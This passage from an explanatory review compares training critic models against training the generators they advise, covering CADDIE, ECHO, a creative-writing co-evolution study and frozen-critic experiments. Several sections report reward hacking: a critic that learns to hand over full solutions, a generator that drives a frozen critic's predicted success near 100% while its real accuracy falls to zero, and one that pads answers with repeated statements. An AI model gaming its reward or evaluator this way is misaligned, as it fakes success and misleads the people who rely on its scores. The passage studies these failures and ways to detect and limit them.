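With the supplied passages, the trained agent alone scored 2.8 points higher than the original agent with a critic. That is about one standard error, so the two approaches performed roughly equally. Training the critic didn't save effort either, since it had as many parameters as the agent and took 2,000 updates, while the researchers kept the version of the agent from update 1,120.

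A second comparison comes from creative writing, which has no answer key. *Co-Evolving Actor-Conditioned Critics for Non-Verifiable Generation* used Qwen3-8B as the generator, which scored 72.33 on the WritingBench test. Each critic was tested in two setups. In one, the frozen generator revised its draft after reading the critique. In the other, the generator was trained to prefer its revisions to its drafts, and it then wrote without a critic.

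| Source of critiques | Frozen generator, revising | Trained generator, no critic |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained 120-billion-parameter model | 73.82 | 75.41 |
| Critic rewarded for good critiques | 74.23 | 75.18 |
| Critic rewarded for good revisions | 74.44 | 75.63 |
| Critic rewarded for both, and for the link between them | 75.11 | 75.96 |

The trained generator did better in every row. One reason may be that, before training, a judge model removed revisions that were no better than the draft, while the frozen generator's score includes all its revisions.

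The trained generator is also cheaper per answer, because it writes only once. Suppose training the generator costs $10,000 more than training a critic, and the critic adds 2 cents to each answer. The frozen generator and its critic are then cheaper in total for the first 500,000 answers and more expensive after that. They stay cheaper if the critic shortens the generator's work enough to cover its own cost, as it did for one of Gandhi and colleagues' coding agents.

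These results favour training the generator when a developer has its weights, a single task and a lot of traffic. The case for a critic is stronger when the weights are unavailable, when several generators need improving, or when the generator will soon be out of date.

### What happens when the generator changes

Fine-tuning improves one set of weights, so a developer who switches to a newer model has to repeat it, but can reuse a critic. The critic trained with the original 4-billion-parameter agent brought Qwen3.8-27B to 55.9% with the supplied passages. That is higher than the small agent reached through its own training, though the larger model costs more to run.

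But a critic doesn't help every new generator. The same critic added only 2.0 points to the trained version of the agent it had learned from, probably because the agent's training on the same task and reward had already removed the mistakes the critic had learned to correct. Other mistakes remained, since the critic trained with the improved agent added 13.9 points. Lack of room for improvement can't be the main reason for the small gain, because the original critic added 9.3 points to Qwen3.8-27B, which started at 46.6%, close to the trained agent's 49.7%.

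With Wikipedia, the older critic instead did about 1 point better than the new one, a difference well within the margin of error. The researchers had also trained the new critic only on supplied passages, so this setting differed from its training.

Polezhaev and colleagues conclude that training the generator and training a critic complement each other. The supplied-passage result supports this, though the best system had two rounds of training. An agent that stops improving under one training method might still improve under another.

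The writing study also tested how much less a critic helps when it was trained with a different generator from the one it is used to train. It trained three critics in the same way, each with a different generator, and then used each critic to train Qwen3-8B. The critic trained with Qwen3-8B raised that model's score by 3.63 points, compared with 2.75 for the critic trained with Qwen3-4B and 2.29 for the one trained with Llama-3.2-3B. The two mismatched critics therefore produced 76% and 63% of the matched critic's gain.

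### When the critic becomes the solver

CADDIE's critics have instructions to advise the agent without completing the task. When Polezhaev and colleagues trained a critic this way on step-by-step mathematics, it increasingly wrote out solutions for the generator to follow. This began after a few hundred updates. They don't report how often it happened, but they explain why the reward favours it:

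1. A critique earns the average success of the generator's attempts after reading it.
2. A hint leaves the generator some work, so some attempts fail. Suppose the hint "check what 'half as many again' means" leads to the right total in three attempts out of five. It earns 0.6.
3. A full solution leaves only copying. It earns 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong.
4. Training compares the critiques in a group. Suppose a group of eight has four such hints, three right solutions and one wrong one. The mean reward is 0.675 and the standard deviation 0.315, so each right solution gets an advantage of +1.03, each hint −0.24 and the wrong solution −2.14.
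5. The update makes right solutions more likely, and hints and wrong solutions less likely. No critique can earn more than 1, so a hint that sometimes fails can never overtake a right solution.

In this example, the critic does better by writing solutions, which are right 75% of the time, than by giving hints, which work only 60% of the time. A critic that starts out as a weaker solver may still end up writing solutions, because training reinforces its right solutions and discourages its wrong ones.

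Once the generator only copies the critic's answers, the pair is exactly as accurate as the critic would be alone. A critic that solves 75% of problems would improve a generator that solves 60%, but it would lower the accuracy of one that solves 90% if that generator copied too. The critic is then much less useful for other generators. The argument that judging is easier than producing also no longer applies, because the critic is producing the answers.

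This collapse is less likely on tasks that require new observations. On MuSiQue, the critic reads what the agent has found but can't search itself. Unless it can supply the missing fact without searching, it can't write the answer, and its most useful feedback is what the agent should look for.

This protection disappears once the evidence is in the text, so a critic can supply the answer even in a search task. In one DeepDive task, the agent had to name a research paper and had already found it. The feedback from CADDIE's critic included the instruction to "return the final answer" and the paper's exact title. The advice was good, and an untrained critic at the same point led the agent to run more searches, which used up its budget.

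A developer could test for the collapse in several ways. The simplest is to track how many critiques contain the final answer during training, although this misses solutions that stop one step short. Another is to swap critiques between two different wrong responses to the same question. "Check the last addition" helps a response that reached 110 by adding incorrectly, but not one that reached 60 by misreading the question, whereas a full solution helps both. A third is to pair the critic with weak and strong generators. If all the generators become about as accurate as the critic solving the problems alone, they are probably copying its solutions.

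Swapping critiques between questions wouldn't reveal the collapse, because a full solution is also specific to its question. The writing study ran this control with its best critic. Matched critiques raised the frozen generator's score by 2.78 points, compared with 0.55 for critiques of other drafts and 0.97 for a second attempt with no critique. The critic's feedback was therefore specific to the example.

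### Critics for a generator in training

A frozen generator keeps making the same kinds of mistakes, so its critic can stay fixed too, but a generator's mistakes change during training. In *No More Stale Feedback*, Li, Jiang and colleagues (2026) used Gemini 2.5 Pro to describe the causes of an agent's failures early, midway and late in training. The most common causes shifted on all four tasks, though some old errors persisted on the two more complex ones.

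Their method, ECHO, trains both models at once. The agent attempts a task and an external program or model scores the attempt from 0 to 1. The critic reads the attempt and its score and writes eight diagnoses, and the agent tries again once with each. The agent learns from the scores of its new attempts. The critic's reward is

ln((1.1 − old score) / (1.1 − new score)),

which gives more credit for improvements near the top of the scale. Raising a score from 0.10 to 0.15 earns 0.05, while raising it from 0.90 to 0.95 earns 0.29. Without this weighting, the critic would have little reason to look for the small flaws in a nearly perfect attempt.

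The table compares ECHO with ordinary reinforcement learning and with a version of ECHO with a frozen critic. The tasks are online shopping (WebShop), household chores (ALFWorld), science experiments (SciWorld) and answering questions by search (DeepSearch).

| Agent | Critic during training | WebShop | ALFWorld | SciWorld | DeepSearch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | None | 82.37 | 87.50 | 79.14 | 33.25 |
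| Qwen3-4B | Frozen | 83.60 | 85.75 | 68.58 | 40.25 |
| Qwen3-4B | Trained with the agent | 90.03 | 91.25 | 82.88 | 47.25 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | None | 83.55 | 89.50 | 81.24 | 42.25 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Frozen | 84.99 | 92.50 | 72.19 | 42.50 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Trained with the agent | 89.97 | 93.75 | 85.63 | 46.75 |

Training the critic with the agent gave the best score in every column. On SciWorld, using a frozen critic scored 9 to 11 points lower than using no critic. Li and colleagues say that freezing the critic hurt scores most on ALFWorld and SciWorld, but in their results it lowered scores least on ALFWorld, out of the four tasks, with both agents.

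They attribute the losses to stale feedback. The WebShop training curve fits this explanation, since the frozen critic looked strong early on and fell behind later. But if the critic was frozen from the start, it had never learned to criticise, so poor advice throughout could explain some of the loss. A cleaner test would be to train a critic with an early version of the agent, freeze it, and measure how its usefulness changes as the agent improves.

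In the writing study, the researchers instead alternated between the two models for three rounds, each time training the critic with the current generator and then training the generator on revisions made with the new critic's help. This raised the WritingBench score to 76.72, compared with 75.96 when they trained each model once on the same total number of examples. Three human judges compared answers to 50 prompts, and a majority preferred the alternating version on 36 and the version trained once on 5. Alternating also let the generator learn from its own more recent drafts, so the gain may not be due only to a more up-to-date critic.

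### Training a generator against a frozen critic

The opposite arrangement freezes the critic and trains the generator to raise the score the critic gives it. Two studies from autumn 2026 got different results. Both used value functions, the older kind of critic, so the results are only indirect evidence about critics that read and comment on text.

Han, Hu and Liu (2026), in *Backpropagating Verifier Rewards Through Continuous Flow Language Models*, trained an unusual 105-million-parameter language model. It represents its whole answer as lists of numbers, refines them over many steps, and turns them into words only at the end. A critic predicts from the unfinished numbers whether the answer will be right. The researchers calculated which changes to the numbers would raise the predicted chance of a right answer, and adjusted the generator's weights to produce those changes.

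When the generator was trained against a frozen critic, its accuracy on Game of 24 rose from 44.0% to 49.3% and then fell to 0.5%. After 250 updates, the critic predicted a success rate of about 95%, while 78% of the training answers were right. By update 1,500, it predicted nearly 100%, and none of the answers were right. Using a better-trained critic didn't prevent the drop in accuracy. When the researchers kept updating the critic on the generator's latest answers, accuracy reached 58.2% and ended at 57.5%.

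In *Unlocking the Critic*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) got a more stable result with Qwen3-4B on mathematics. They froze a critic that had been trained in an earlier run on about 560,000 attempts marked right or wrong. They corrected its scores for a bias towards short answers, then converted them into a reward of 1 above a cut-off and 0 below it. Over about 310 updates, the critic's ability to rank right answers above wrong ones did not decline significantly.

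The most important difference is probably how much the generator could gain by exploiting the critic. Han and colleagues' generator received precise directions for raising the critic's score, including ones unrelated to correctness. The Qwen generator's only feedback was whether its finished answers passed, so it could find an exploit only by chance. It also gained nothing from raising the score of an answer that already passed.

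A further experiment in *Unlocking the Critic* supports the second part of this explanation. It kept the same critic but rewarded the generator with the score itself, corrected for length. Accuracy on a set of competition problems rose from 21.2% to 29.2%, higher than training with an answer key reached, and then fell to 16.2%. The generator had begun to pad its responses, stating its answer 68 times in an average response, up from about twice. With no length correction, it shortened its responses by 35% instead. The two studies also differ in model, task and number of updates, so comparing them can't show how much the precise directions contributed.

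With the yes-or-no reward, the critic still ranked answers well, but its cut-off became too lenient. The share of answers it rewarded exceeded the share that were right by up to 1 percentage point at the start and by about 5 points after 300 updates. The test was fairly mild because the generator had little left to learn. Its average accuracy on four test sets rose from 40.0% to 41.1% with the frozen critic and to 41.8% with an answer key. A longer run or a generator with less prior training might have tested the critic harder.

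Freezing the critic reduced the time per update by 28% because only one model had to be trained. A 300-update run with the frozen critic took 281 GPU-hours, but preparing the critic had taken about 900. That preparation also produced the generator that the run started from.

*ExecuCritic* (2026) protects against exploitation differently, by adjusting how much the critic's score counts. It trains a generator to write programs and rewards each program based on both its test results and the critic's score. The critic's score gets more weight when its ranking of a group of programs closely matches the ranking from the tests, and has no effect when the two rankings are unrelated. The method therefore needs tests for every training problem, and when all the programs in a group get the same test result, the tests provide no ranking to compare with the critic's.

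### One model in both roles

A developer who can train the generator can also teach it to critique its own answers, so only one model has to run. Polezhaev and colleagues cite ICRL, a 2026 method by Lin and colleagues that trains one model as both solver and critic. *Critique-Coder* (2025) mixes ordinary programming problems with tasks in which the model judges a solution and earns a reward if its verdict is right. A 4-billion-parameter model trained on this mixture scored 59.0 on a set of programming problems, 2.4 points more than one trained only to solve them.

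Training only on judging did worse than training only on solving, which the paper attributes to the fact that the model was tested on solving. *Learning to Self-Verify* had found the two about equally good for mathematics. The results may differ because training on judging improves problem solving more in some subjects than in others, but the two studies also used different models and training data.

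*SAGE* (2026) goes further and trains one model to write problems, plan solutions, carry them out and act as critic. When answers can be checked, an external checker decides whether they are right, and the critic scores only the problems, plans and format. This limits the damage if the model, as critic, approves its own mistakes. On tasks without a checker, a shared model has the same weakness as any model that judges its own answers, and its developer can't replace the critic without replacing the generator.
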